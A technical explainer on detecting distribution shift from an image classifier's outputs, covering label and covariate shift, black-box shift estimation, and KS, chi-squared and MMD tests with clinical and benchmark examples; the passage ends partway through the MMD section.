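# Detecting distribution shift from a model's outputs, and testing the detectors on image benchmarks

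## What distribution shift is and what a black-box detector is asked to do

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual evidence of its quality is its accuracy measured before deployment, which holds only for pictures like those used in the measurement. The classifier also returns a class for every picture, however unfamiliar, so it keeps running without any visible error when the pictures change.

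*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical clinic. A team trains a pneumonia model on the previous year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the deployed model labels roughly 0.1% of new patients positive, but then it labels 5% of one week's patients positive. The model is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. The team can't recompute the model's accuracy because it has no confirmed diagnoses for the new patients.

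An outbreak would explain the jump. The true rate might even exceed 5%, since a model trained on data where pneumonia was rare will lean towards "healthy" in doubtful cases. But a new X-ray machine whose images confuse the model could produce the same figure. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a change in how images look can move a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is.

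Black-box shift detection (BBSD), a term from the 2018 paper, is a way to catch the January change from the classifier's outputs alone. The detector compares the outputs on a reference set (held-out images of the training type) with those on a window (a batch of recent deployment images), and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. An alarm is evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show what caused the difference or how it affects accuracy. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, still count alarms over harmless changes as a weakness of tests that compare distributions without labels.

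### Kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. The source distribution $p$ is the one from which the training data came, and the target distribution $q$ is the one that supplies the data in deployment. Both are distributions over pairs of image and label, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting such a distribution into factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$$

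The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label given the image does not, so $q(x,y) = q(x)\,p(y|x)$. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner or start to serve an older population, while a given image still supports the same diagnosis as before. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats a new patient population as covariate shift but calls a new scanner "acquisition shift", because it changes only how the anatomy is measured. Roschewitz and colleagues call both covariate shift, which is a looser and more convenient usage.

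Label shift reverses the roles. The class proportions change while the images within each class keep their distribution, so $q(x,y) = q(y)\,p(x|y)$. An outbreak fits this description: more patients have pneumonia, and pneumonia looks on an X-ray as it always did. So does a mismatch that engineers create themselves, since, as Lipton and colleagues point out, they commonly train vision systems on equal numbers of each class although real tasks rarely supply them. Label shift generally changes $p(y|x)$ too. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence during an epidemic. (Roschewitz and colleagues write label shift with $p(y|x)$ held constant. If that were so, a change in class proportions could come only from a change in the images, which is covariate shift again, so the 2018 definition is the one to keep.)

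The relation between image and label can also change on its own. Castro and colleagues describe health centres in one project that use different grading scales, or that have trainees rather than senior radiologists label the images, so the same image would get different labels at different centres. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives another example, in which a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 in patients before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards. If the mix of images stays the same, a detector that uses only images or outputs cannot detect this kind of change.

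Which assumption suits a task depends on how the labels arise. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether someone could have changed the label by digitally editing the image first. Editing a photo of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result. The disease produces the appearance, so label shift is a natural assumption. If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" after looking at the photo, an edit could change it, which points towards covariate shift. Real cases are often mixtures. For example, image quality and disease proportions both change when a tumour model built on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients is used in clinics with weaker scanners and younger patients.

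### What a classifier returns, and what "black box" means

For each image a neural classifier computes one raw score per class and then converts the scores into a softmax output, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_C$ for $C$ classes, the entry for class $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The hard label is the class with the largest softmax entry, and it discards the scores themselves. Suppose the pneumonia model used to give healthy patients a pneumonia score of about 0.03 and, after a scanner change, gives them 0.40. Their hard labels are all still "healthy", so a detector that counts hard labels detects no change, even though the softmax outputs have changed substantially.

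The embedding is the vector of activations in a late layer of the network, before the class scores. It is usually longer than a ten-class softmax output and can retain features of the image that are lost in the final scores. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, it has 2,048 numbers.

In 2018, "black box" strictly meant that a method used only a predictor's outputs. Lipton and colleagues' method worked this way with any predictor, such as a neural network or a boosted decision tree, even a biased or inaccurate one, as long as its pattern of errors met one condition. They proved that under label shift, the predicted labels are enough to reveal a change in class proportions. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), the first broad comparison of such detectors on images, also used only outputs in its BBSD methods, with one version for softmax outputs and another for hard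 labels.

Later papers use the term more loosely. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) also count tests on embeddings as BBSD, and state that their own detector has access to the model's final layers. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses "black-box shifts" to mean shifts of unknown type, which its method looks for in an embedding space.

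A clinic that buys its classifier as an online service may receive hard labels and perhaps softmax outputs, but almost never embeddings, so good results with embeddings don't show that a detector would work for that clinic. The clinic could instead run a separate network on the images, as Roschewitz and colleagues do with encoders trained without labels. This requires the images but no access to the classifier, and the test no longer examines the classifier's behaviour.

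### The logic of a two-sample test

Outputs vary from week to week even when nothing has changed, so a detector needs a rule for how much variation to tolerate. If the pneumonia model reads 1,000 X-rays a week at a positive rate of 0.1%, it averages one positive a week, but some weeks have none and others have two or three.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The probability of two or more positives in a week is about 0.26, so two positives are no reason for concern. The probability is 0.08 for three or more, 0.019 for four or more, and 0.004 for five or more. The team must choose in advance a significance level, the p-value below which it will raise an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues set it at 0.05, a common convention, so the clinic's detector would raise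 an alarm at four or more positives.

Two rates describe how well such a rule works. The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the share of unshifted windows that set off the alarm. A valid test keeps this rate at or below the significance level, which is 5% here. The rule's actual rate is 1.9%, because counts are whole numbers and no threshold gives a rate of exactly 5%. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day, would produce about 18 false alarms in a year without any shift.

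The detection rate, or power, is the share of shifted windows that set off the alarm. Unlike the false-alarm rate, it has no single value, because it depends on the size of the shift and of the window. If the model's positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, a window of 1,000 X-rays triggers the alarm about 74% of the time. With only 200 X-rays, the threshold falls to two positives, and the detection rate for the same shift is about 26%. The jump to 5% in the original example would almost always trigger the alarm at either window size. A detection rate therefore means little without the window size and the kind of shift, and a detector that raises no alarm may simply have had too few images to detect a shift.

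The example simplifies by treating the source rate of 0.1% as known. A two-sample test instead treats the reference set and the window as two samples, each subject to chance, and checks whether one distribution could plausibly have produced both. It can also compare whole distributions of softmax outputs rather than a single count, for instance by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The reasoning from null hypothesis to alarm is the same.

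### Windows and single images

Per-image out-of-distribution detection, a related field, checks whether each individual image is unlike the training data. It differs from distribution shift detection in an important way, because some shifts involve no such images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares the two approaches on aerial photographs.

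Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits normally sees each digit about equally often, and one week 40% of the images are sevens. Each seven looks normal, so a detector that checks images one at a time has no basis for flagging any of them, but comparing the whole week's images with the reference set reveals the change. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes a medical equivalent, in which a company validates an eye-disease model on a mixed population and a hospital then uses it mainly on one subgroup. Every retinal photograph resembles some of the validation images, so conventional outlier detection is unsuitable. The change can still do harm. In the paper's data, the model caught between 50% and 79% of patients with referable diabetic retinopathy, depending on their ethnic group.

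Tests on a window of images have the opposite weakness. Rabanser and colleagues say that their framework cannot decide whether a given image is foreign. They also found shift hard to detect when only 10% of the images in a window were altered, and suggest that outlier detection may work better in that case. A self-driving car that meets one bizarre object has to detect that object without waiting for a window to fill.

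Single images can be weak evidence of a shift even when every image comes from a new source. Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on another, where the accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. On that network, the six per-image methods they tried reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. AUROC here is the probability that an image from the new collection gets a higher score than one from the original collection, with 0.5 for guessing. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the new images, the methods also flagged at least 83% of the original ones.

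Pooling scores over several images makes a shift easier to detect. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.72 means that the curves' centres are about 0.84 standard deviations apart, so the curves overlap heavily. The average over 16 independent images has a quarter of the spread of a single score, so the same gap becomes about 3.4 standard errors, which a test will usually detect. This calculation is rough, and neighbouring aerial or video frames are seldom independent, but it explains why window-level methods can succeed where verdicts on single images are poor, and why detection rates in Almansour and Tonguz's experiments generally rose as windows grew from 16 to 64 images.

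A hybrid method scores every image separately, then compares the scores in the window with those in the reference set. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this method with two scores that take little compute, and report that such methods can miss changes in the population as a whole. Reducing each image to one number before the comparison discards other information, often including the image's class.

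### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the evidence on these detectors comes from three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits in greyscale. CIFAR-10, according to its co-creator Krizhevsky, contains small colour photographs in ten classes of equal size. The version of ImageNet that researchers normally use for classification contains web photographs of a thousand kinds of animals and objects.

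| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Numbers per image | Classes | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 10 | 70,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 60,000 |
| ImageNet | varies, commonly cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 after cropping | 1,000 | about 1.28 million for training, 50,000 for validation |

Rabanser and colleagues ran their main experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bar-Shalom and colleagues, who moved to ImageNet, describe the two small datasets as "proxies" for a source distribution, but it is unclear how good these proxies are. ImageNet increases the softmax output from ten numbers to a thousand, so chance differences can appear in more places. A window of 100 images holds about ten of each class on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but leaves at least 900 ImageNet classes without an example. A laboratory test might also add noise of a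 known strength to clean images, whereas nobody chooses the shift in deployment, and moving from one aerial collection to another changes places, cameras and image quality together. A detector's excellent record on digits therefore comes from a test that differs from deployment in several ways, and separate experiments are needed to find out which differences matter.

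## Check what a model's outputs can and cannot reveal

Lipton and colleagues proved in 2018 that predicted labels reveal a change in class proportions, but their proof holds only under label shift and only for classifiers that meet a condition their owners can check before deployment. Under other kinds of shift, a change in the outputs still proves that the images changed, but the images can also change without affecting the outputs.

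### From predicted labels to class proportions

Let $f$ be the deployed classifier and $\hat y = f(x)$ the hard label it gives to image $x$. The classifier gives the label $i$ to some fixed set of possible images. The share of class-$j$ images that get this label is therefore the probability that an image of class $j$ falls into that set. Under label shift, the images within each class keep their distribution, so this probability is the same in the source and the target:

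$$q(\hat y=i\,|\,y=j) = p(\hat y=i\,|\,y=j)$$

In the clinic, this means the model correctly flags the same fraction of pneumonia patients during an outbreak as before it, and wrongly flags the same fraction of healthy patients.

Every image with predicted label $i$ belongs to some true class, so adding up over the true classes gives the total frequency of that label:

$$q(\hat y=i) = \sum_j p(\hat y=i\,|\,y=j)\,q(y=j)$$

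The probabilities $p(\hat y=i\,|\,y=j)$ make up the classifier's confusion matrix $M$, with one row per predicted class and one column per true class. Write $q_{\hat y}$ for the list of predicted-label frequencies and $q_y$ for the list of class proportions. Then $q_{\hat y} = M q_y$ in the target and $p_{\hat y} = M p_y$ in the source, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$q_{\hat y} - p_{\hat y} = M\,(q_y - p_y)$$

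A square matrix is invertible if it maps only the zero vector to zero. So if $M$ is invertible, the left side is zero only when the class proportions are equal, which proves the detection result.

The owner can also use the same equation to measure the shift, since $q_y = M^{-1} q_{\hat y}$. The owner estimates $M$ from labelled reference images and $q_{\hat y}$ by counting predictions in the window, so the deployment images don't need labels. Lipton and colleagues named this method black-box shift estimation (BBSE). Epidemiologists had published a forerunner for screening tests in 1966.

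Take a pneumonia model with a sensitivity of 90% (the share of sick patients it flags) and a specificity of 95% (the share of healthy patients it clears). If 1% of patients have pneumonia, the share of positive predictions is

$$0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99 = 0.0585$$

or 5.85%, most of them false. Suppose that the share later rises to 10%. If $\pi$ is the new prevalence, then $0.10 = 0.90\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)$, which gives $\pi = 0.05/0.85$, or about 5.9%. The number of predicted positives hasn't even doubled, but pneumonia has become almost six times as common. A positive prediction also means more than it did, because about 53% of flagged patients now have the disease, up from 15%.

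### When the assumptions fail

The derivation holds only if the shift is a pure label shift, every class seen in deployment also occurs in the source data, and $M$ is invertible.

The label-shift assumption is the hardest to check. Suppose the patient population is unchanged, but the clinic has bought a new scanner whose images lower the model's specificity from 95% to 90.8%. The share of positive predictions again rises to 10%, and BBSE again estimates a prevalence of 5.9%, although the true figure is still 1%.

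| Per 10,000 patients | Before | Outbreak | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 100 | 588 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 529 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 495 | 471 | 910 |
| Total flagged | 585 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A clinic that trusted the estimate would prepare for an outbreak that isn't happening. If it also adjusted the model to the supposed higher prevalence, the model would flag even more healthy people.

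*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 women in the UK, 1.7% of whom had cancer by the study's definition. The system's sensitivity was 54.1% and its specificity 94.3%. It flagged 6.3% of the women imaged on an older model of mammography machine, but 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model by the same maker. Putting 10.9% into the formula, with the overall sensitivity and specificity, gives a cancer prevalence of about 11% among women imaged on the newer machine, roughly six times the overall figure. Such a large difference is hardly believable, so most of the change must have come from the images.

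Such changes in equipment are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, which were most of the machines in the UK screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and dose levels. The audit used the technical data stored with the images and did not measure the effect on any AI system.

The predicted frequencies cannot show which explanation is right, because an invertible $M$ always yields exactly one answer, whatever caused the change. Occasionally the answer is impossible, which points to chance or to something other than prevalence. If the clinic's positives fell to 3%, for example, the formula would give a prevalence of −2.4%. For a more general check, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the reference images to match the estimated class proportions, then comparing them with the window on a richer set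 of image features. If only the proportions changed, the two should agree up to sampling error. Roschewitz and colleagues later based their procedure for distinguishing kinds of shift on the same idea.

Errors can be large if nobody checks whether the distribution within each class has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) compared methods for estimating the proportions of two classes. Every method tested got markedly worse when that distribution changed, including one of the best performers under label shift.

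A class that is missing from the source data causes a different error. Suppose a digit classifier's source data contains no nines, and the classifier labels 60% of nines as fours and 40% as sevens. The detector would probably flag an influx of nines, but BBSE would estimate an increase in fours and sevens because $M$ has no column for nines.

### Why better classifiers detect smaller shifts

Even an invertible matrix can shrink a change in class proportions until chance variation hides it. The smallest singular value of $M$, written $\sigma_{\min}$, is the smallest factor by which $M$ can scale the length of a vector, so

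$$\lVert q_{\hat y} - p_{\hat y} \rVert \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}\,\lVert q_y - p_y \rVert$$

With two classes, the exact factor for a change in proportions is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.85 in the clinic. So if prevalence rises by five percentage points, the share of positive predictions rises by 4.25 points. In a window of 1,000 patients, that is nearly six standard deviations of chance variation. A poor model with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a factor of 0.2, so its share of positive predictions rises by only one point, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which the test would rarely detect.

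The factor is zero when the classifier predicts labels in the same proportions for two classes. Suppose it labels 90% of cats "cat" and 10% "dog", and does the same with dogs. The two columns of $M$ are then identical, so $\sigma_{\min}=0$. If dogs replaced all the cats in the window, the predicted frequencies would stay the same while accuracy on those images fell from 90% to 10%. The predicted frequencies could still reveal trucks replacing cats, because only exchanges between cats and dogs leave them unchanged.

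No other calculation on the same outputs can remove this limitation. Garg, Wu and colleagues (*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, 2020) showed that if the distributions of outputs for the different classes are linearly dependent (one is a weighted sum of others), two different sets of class proportions can fit the data equally well. Linear independence is still central to newer theory. In *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), it guarantees that the confusion matrix is invertible.

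According to Lipton and colleagues, the condition holds in the typical case where a classifier predicts each class more often for images of that class than for images of any other. This is a good rule of thumb, though counterexamples exist with four classes. A classifier that is right on more than half of the images of every class always satisfies the condition, because each diagonal entry of $M$ then exceeds the sum of the other entries in its column. If a rare class never gets the top score, its row of $M$ contains only zeros and hard labels fail, but average softmax outputs may still work. If they don't, the owner can merge the classes that the classifier confuses and estimate their combined share.

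The 2018 paper also bounds the error of the estimate. With $n$ labelled source images, $m$ unlabelled target images, $k$ classes and $w$ for the list of ratios $q(y)/p(y)$, the estimate $\hat w$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\log n}{n} + \frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant. Here $\sigma_{\min}$ belongs to a variant of $M$ in which each column is multiplied by that class's share of the source data. Halving it makes the bound four times as large. For a perfect classifier it equals the share of the rarest class, so in the clinic it cannot exceed 0.01 however good the model is. This is one reason why Lipton and colleagues recommend building training sets with equal class proportions where the builder has the choice. They also suggest using the singular value to choose between classifiers,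 since estimating it takes only labelled source data.

### The 2018 experiment on MNIST

Lipton and colleagues tested the detection result on handwritten digits. They randomly split MNIST's 60,000 training images into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 images each, then removed a fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets. Removing half of the fives, for example, leaves them at about 5% of the images in those two sets, against roughly 10% in the test set. They trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units as the classifier, making five passes over the data. They then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare its predictions on the validation and test sets.

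For comparison, they ran a kernel two-sample test, a faster relative of maximum mean discrepancy, directly on the images. They also ran an "oracle" that compared the true labels of the two sets. No deployed detector could make this comparison, but it shows roughly how well a test could perform if the classifier made no mistakes.

Without any shift, the p-values of the black-box test were spread evenly between zero and one, so a 5% significance level gives about 5% false alarms. With half of the fives removed, the test had more power than the kernel test and came close to the oracle. The advantage over the kernel test makes sense, because a test on images has to find a difference among 784 pixel values, most of which are unrelated to the number of fives, while the classifier reduces each image to the one fact that has changed.

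As the theory predicts, better classifiers gave more powerful tests. With 80% of the fives removed, a network trained for one pass gave a much less powerful test than one trained for five passes. The smallest singular value also rose with training.

The experiment is a fair test of the theorem because removing images of one class at random produces an exact label shift. For the same reason, it provides no evidence about shifts caused by new scanners or blurred images. Rabanser and colleagues studied such shifts in their larger comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

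### Better estimates from the same outputs

Maximum-likelihood estimation uses the scores that hard labels discard. It finds the class proportions that make the window's softmax outputs most probable. The method needs a calibrated classifier, meaning that among images with a score of 0.7 for some class, about 70% belong to that class. Neural networks usually have to be calibrated on held-out data, and without this step the likelihood method can do worse than BBSE.

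Garg and colleagues compared the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with randomly drawn class proportions. The likelihood method's mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. Its advantage disappeared when they ran it on hard labels alone, so the gain comes from the finer scores rather than from how the method fits them.

Researchers are still improving these estimates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) reports consistently lower errors than the best likelihood methods, again on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) notes that most evaluations in this field have used relatively small datasets, so the ranking of estimators may not hold on larger ones. The 2018 method remains a reference point, and *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*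 (2026) still recommends estimators of its type for measuring a shift from unlabelled data, if there is enough data and the matrix is far from singular.

### What survives without label shift

If the images have the same distribution in source and target, any fixed function of them does too:

$$p(x)=q(x) \;\Rightarrow\; p(f(x))=q(f(x))$$

Therefore, if the distribution of the outputs has changed, so has the distribution of the images. This holds for every kind of shift and every classifier, however bad, as long as $f$ stays fixed. If the supplier of an online service updates its model without notice, the outputs can change while the images stay the same.

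The distribution of images can shift without changing how often the model predicts each label. Equal frequencies of predicted labels show only that the same share of images still falls in each label's region of image space. Within those regions, the images may have changed in any way, including in whether the model labels them correctly.

BBSE also has no version for covariate shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that label shift still holds when the images are replaced with a summary, such as the classifier's outputs, but covariate shift generally does not. Even if each image's label probabilities stay the same, the mix of images that the classifier labels "pneumonia" may change, so that a larger or smaller share of them are true cases.

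A harmful shift can leave the share of positive predictions unchanged. In the earlier example of the clinic at 1% prevalence, a new strain of pneumonia might leave fainter traces on the X-ray, so that sensitivity falls from 90% to 40%. Castro and colleagues call a change in how a disease appears in the body "manifestation shift". If specificity also falls from 95% to 94.5%, the model flags 40 sick and 545 healthy people among 10,000 patients. The total is 585, as before, so the share of positive predictions is still 5.85%, but the model now misses 60 patients with pneumonia instead of 10.

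The same construction works for softmax outputs. Accuracy depends on how outputs match true labels, which a test on outputs alone cannot measure. If the target images receive the same collection of softmax vectors as the source images, but the vectors go to images of the wrong classes, accuracy can fall to zero while the distribution of outputs stays the same.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made such images. They trained networks that can run backwards, turning their final values into an image. These values consist of one score per class and a large remainder that the classification ignores. They combined the scores of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network in reverse. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The ImageNet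 network was about as accurate as a standard 18-layer one, so a weak model does not explain the result. They also produced close approximations of such images for an ordinary 152-layer network.

### How rare are silent failures?

Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are "trivial to construct", and they do not offer their detectors as a defence against attacks. They speculate that without an adversary these shifts "may be exceedingly unlikely". That is reasonable for shifts that leave the distribution of outputs exactly unchanged, since Jacobsen's images had to be deliberately engineered and the faint pneumonia example works only if specificity falls by just the right amount.

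A detector can also fail without an exact coincidence, because it works with finite windows. If sensitivity falls to 40% while specificity stays the same, the share of positives drops from 5.85% to 5.35%, a difference that a window of 1,000 patients would almost never reveal. Softmax outputs help little here. Sick patients make up 1% of the window, so changes in their scores can move the cumulative distribution by at most one percentage point, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need about 37,000 images in each sample for a gap of that size to be significant. Overall accuracy falls by only half a point, so a user who defines harm by overall accuracy might not call this shift harmful, but a clinic that wants to find pneumonia would.

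Hard labels can fail to reveal a shift even when no class is rare. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a blur lowers accuracy from 95% to 60% with the errors spread evenly. Each class then gains as many images as it loses, so every predicted label keeps its 10% share. Real errors are seldom this even, but they can still largely cancel out. The softmax outputs would usually reveal this shift, since classifiers tend to be less confident on blurred images.

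Experiments on medical images show that some natural shifts barely affect even the softmax outputs. Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, and the output-based test detected fewer than 5% of these shifts, no better than its false-alarm rate. On mammograms, with windows of 250 examinations, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners. Tests on image features from a separate network detected at least 80% of the same changes, as long as that network had received some training. These results are evidence against the idea that natural shifts are exceedingly unlikely to leave outputs unchanged. They are weaker evidence about harmful shifts, because a pneumonia model may work equally well on women and men, in which case its outputs need not change much.

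Some scanner changes do harm and are visible in the outputs. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a cancer model's threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner and applied the model to images from three others. On one of them, the model still ranked cancers above healthy cases, but its scores had moved so far that sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.295. Mapping the new scores onto the old distribution raised the figure to 0.651 without any labels. As BBSE attributes the whole change in scores to prevalence, this correction attributes it to the scanner, so it would also erase a change caused by a real outbreak.

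Rabanser and colleagues' speculation is therefore most plausible for softmax outputs, common classes and shifts that alter the features the classifier relies on. It is much less safe to assume for hard labels, or for a rare class whose errors matter more than its frequency suggests.

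## Choose the output, the statistical test and the window size

A detector that compares a classifier's outputs follows the same steps whichever output and test its owner picks:

1. Set aside a reference set of source images that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Run the deployed classifier on the reference set and store the outputs, together with the version of the model and of the code that crops and scales the images.
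3. Fix the significance level, usually 5%, before looking at any deployment data.
4. Decide on a window size and collect that many deployment images.
5. Run the same classifier on the window and test whether its outputs differ from those on the reference set.
6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below the significance level. Otherwise withhold it and start the next window.

An owner who instead tests after every new image and stops at the first p-value below 5% will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed.

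*Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10*, an example from the open-source Python library Alibi Detect, applies this procedure to a 32-layer network. It randomly splits the 10,000 test images into a reference set and an unshifted window of 5,000 each, then runs one test per class. The ten p-values lie between 0.12 and 0.84, far above the threshold of 0.005, so the detector correctly detects no shift.

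### Softmax outputs with one KS test per class

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per image, so a ten-class classifier needs ten tests, one for each class's softmax score. For a given class, let $\hat F_p(z)$ be the share of reference images whose score is at most $z$, and $\hat F_q(z)$ the same share in the window. As $z$ increases, each share climbs from zero to one. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

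$$D = \max_z \left|\hat F_p(z) - \hat F_q(z)\right|$$

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of unshifted windows. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to $0.05/10 = 0.005$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most 5%, however the scores depend on one another.

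With $n$ reference images and $m$ images in the window, the p-value of a single test is approximately

$$2\exp\left(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right)$$

Setting this equal to $\alpha/C$, for an overall level $\alpha$ and $C$ classes, gives the gap at which the detector raises an alarm:

$$D_{\text{alarm}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2C}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

For ten classes, an overall level of 5%, 10,000 reference images and a window of 100, this is

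$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln 400\cdot\frac{10{,}100}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.174$$

Suppose 88% of the reference images have a "cat" score of at most 0.2. If only 70 of the 100 images in the window do, the gap is 0.18 and the detector raises an alarm. If 71 do, the gap is 0.17 and the detector raises no alarm unless the curves are further apart at another score or for another class.

Larger windows lower the threshold. With the same reference set and level, it falls as follows:

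| Images in the window | Gap needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.174 |
| 200 | 0.124 |
| 500 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 |

This pairing suits shifts that change the classifier's confidence, such as blur or noise, and it also responds to changes in class proportions. It was the best overall in the 2018 comparison by Rabanser and colleagues.

The correction can be stricter than necessary. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the guide to the same library, warns that when the tests depend on one another, the false-alarm rate can fall as far as the target divided by the number of tests. This is clearest in a two-class model, whose two scores always sum to one. Both tests find the same gap, so the correction needlessly halves the false-alarm rate to 2.5%. The owner should test only one score, at 5%.

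For more classes, Alibi Detect offers a correction based on the false discovery rate. With ten tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, and so on up to 0.05, and raises an alarm if any p-value is below its threshold. This helps when a shift moves many scores slightly. The guarantee of at most 5% false alarms holds under fewer conditions than Bonferroni's, so the owner should check the false-alarm rate on unshifted windows.

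Separate tests on each class's score can also miss a change in which classes score together on the same image. Suppose a classifier splits its score evenly between "cat" and "dog" on half of the reference images, and between "car" and "truck" on the other half. In the window, it splits its score evenly between "cat" and "car" on half of the images, and between "dog" and "truck" on the other half. Each class still scores 0.5 on half of the images and zero on the rest, so all four gaps are zero even though the classifier now confuses different pairs of classes.

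Running time rarely matters at the sizes in the table, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured 97 seconds per window with a simulated reference set of one million images and an ImageNet network's softmax outputs. They conclude that the method is impractical at that scale, and propose coverage-based detection partly for this reason. By their formula for running time, however, nearly all of it is spent sorting the reference scores. An owner can sort these scores once and then look up each window score in the stored lists, so the objection applies more to standard implementations than to the test itself.

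The Cramér-von Mises test is similar, but it adds up the squared gaps along the whole curve instead of taking the largest gap. Almansour and Tonguz found that it consistently detected one shift between aerial image collections with only 16 images, fewer than some other tests needed. Their main comparison gives detection rates without false-alarm rates, so it's unclear whether the test was more sensitive to the shift or just more likely to raise an alarm on any window.

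### Hard labels with a chi-squared test

If the classifier returns only hard labels, the owner can count how often each label occurs in the reference set and in the window. These counts form a table with two rows and one column per class. Let $O_{ij}$ be the count in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $E_{ij}$ be the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. This is the count to expect if both rows had the same proportions. Pearson's chi-squared statistic is

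$$X^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

Without a shift it follows, approximately, a chi-squared distribution with $C-1$ degrees of freedom. For ten classes, the 5% threshold is 16.9.

Suppose the reference set contains 1,000 predictions of each digit, and a window of 100 contains 25 sevens and eight or nine of every other digit. The statistic is then about 24.6, so the detector raises an alarm. The KS tests could easily miss this shift. If the classifier separates sevens from other digits almost perfectly, the curves for the "seven" score differ by only about 0.15, which is below the KS threshold of 0.174. That threshold must allow for chance gaps in the middle of the curve, where they are largest, but this shift appears near the top, where they are smaller.

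Hard labels can be a better choice than softmax outputs when only the class proportions change. Rabanser and colleagues found softmax outputs more sensitive overall, but most of their simulated shifts altered the images. Hard labels work poorly for shifts that lower the model's confidence without changing its predicted classes.

The test takes very little compute because the reference set reduces to one count per class. Its approximate p-value becomes unreliable when many expected counts are below about five. A window of 20 images has an expected count of two per class, so the owner would have to merge classes or compute the p-value by reshuffling the data.

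### Softmax outputs or embeddings with MMD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors instead of one coordinate at a time. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. Rabanser and colleagues used

$$\kappa(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\lVert u-v\rVert^2\right)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. They set $\sigma$ to the median distance between vectors in the pooled data. If $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the reference vectors and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ the window vectors, the estimate of the squared MMD is

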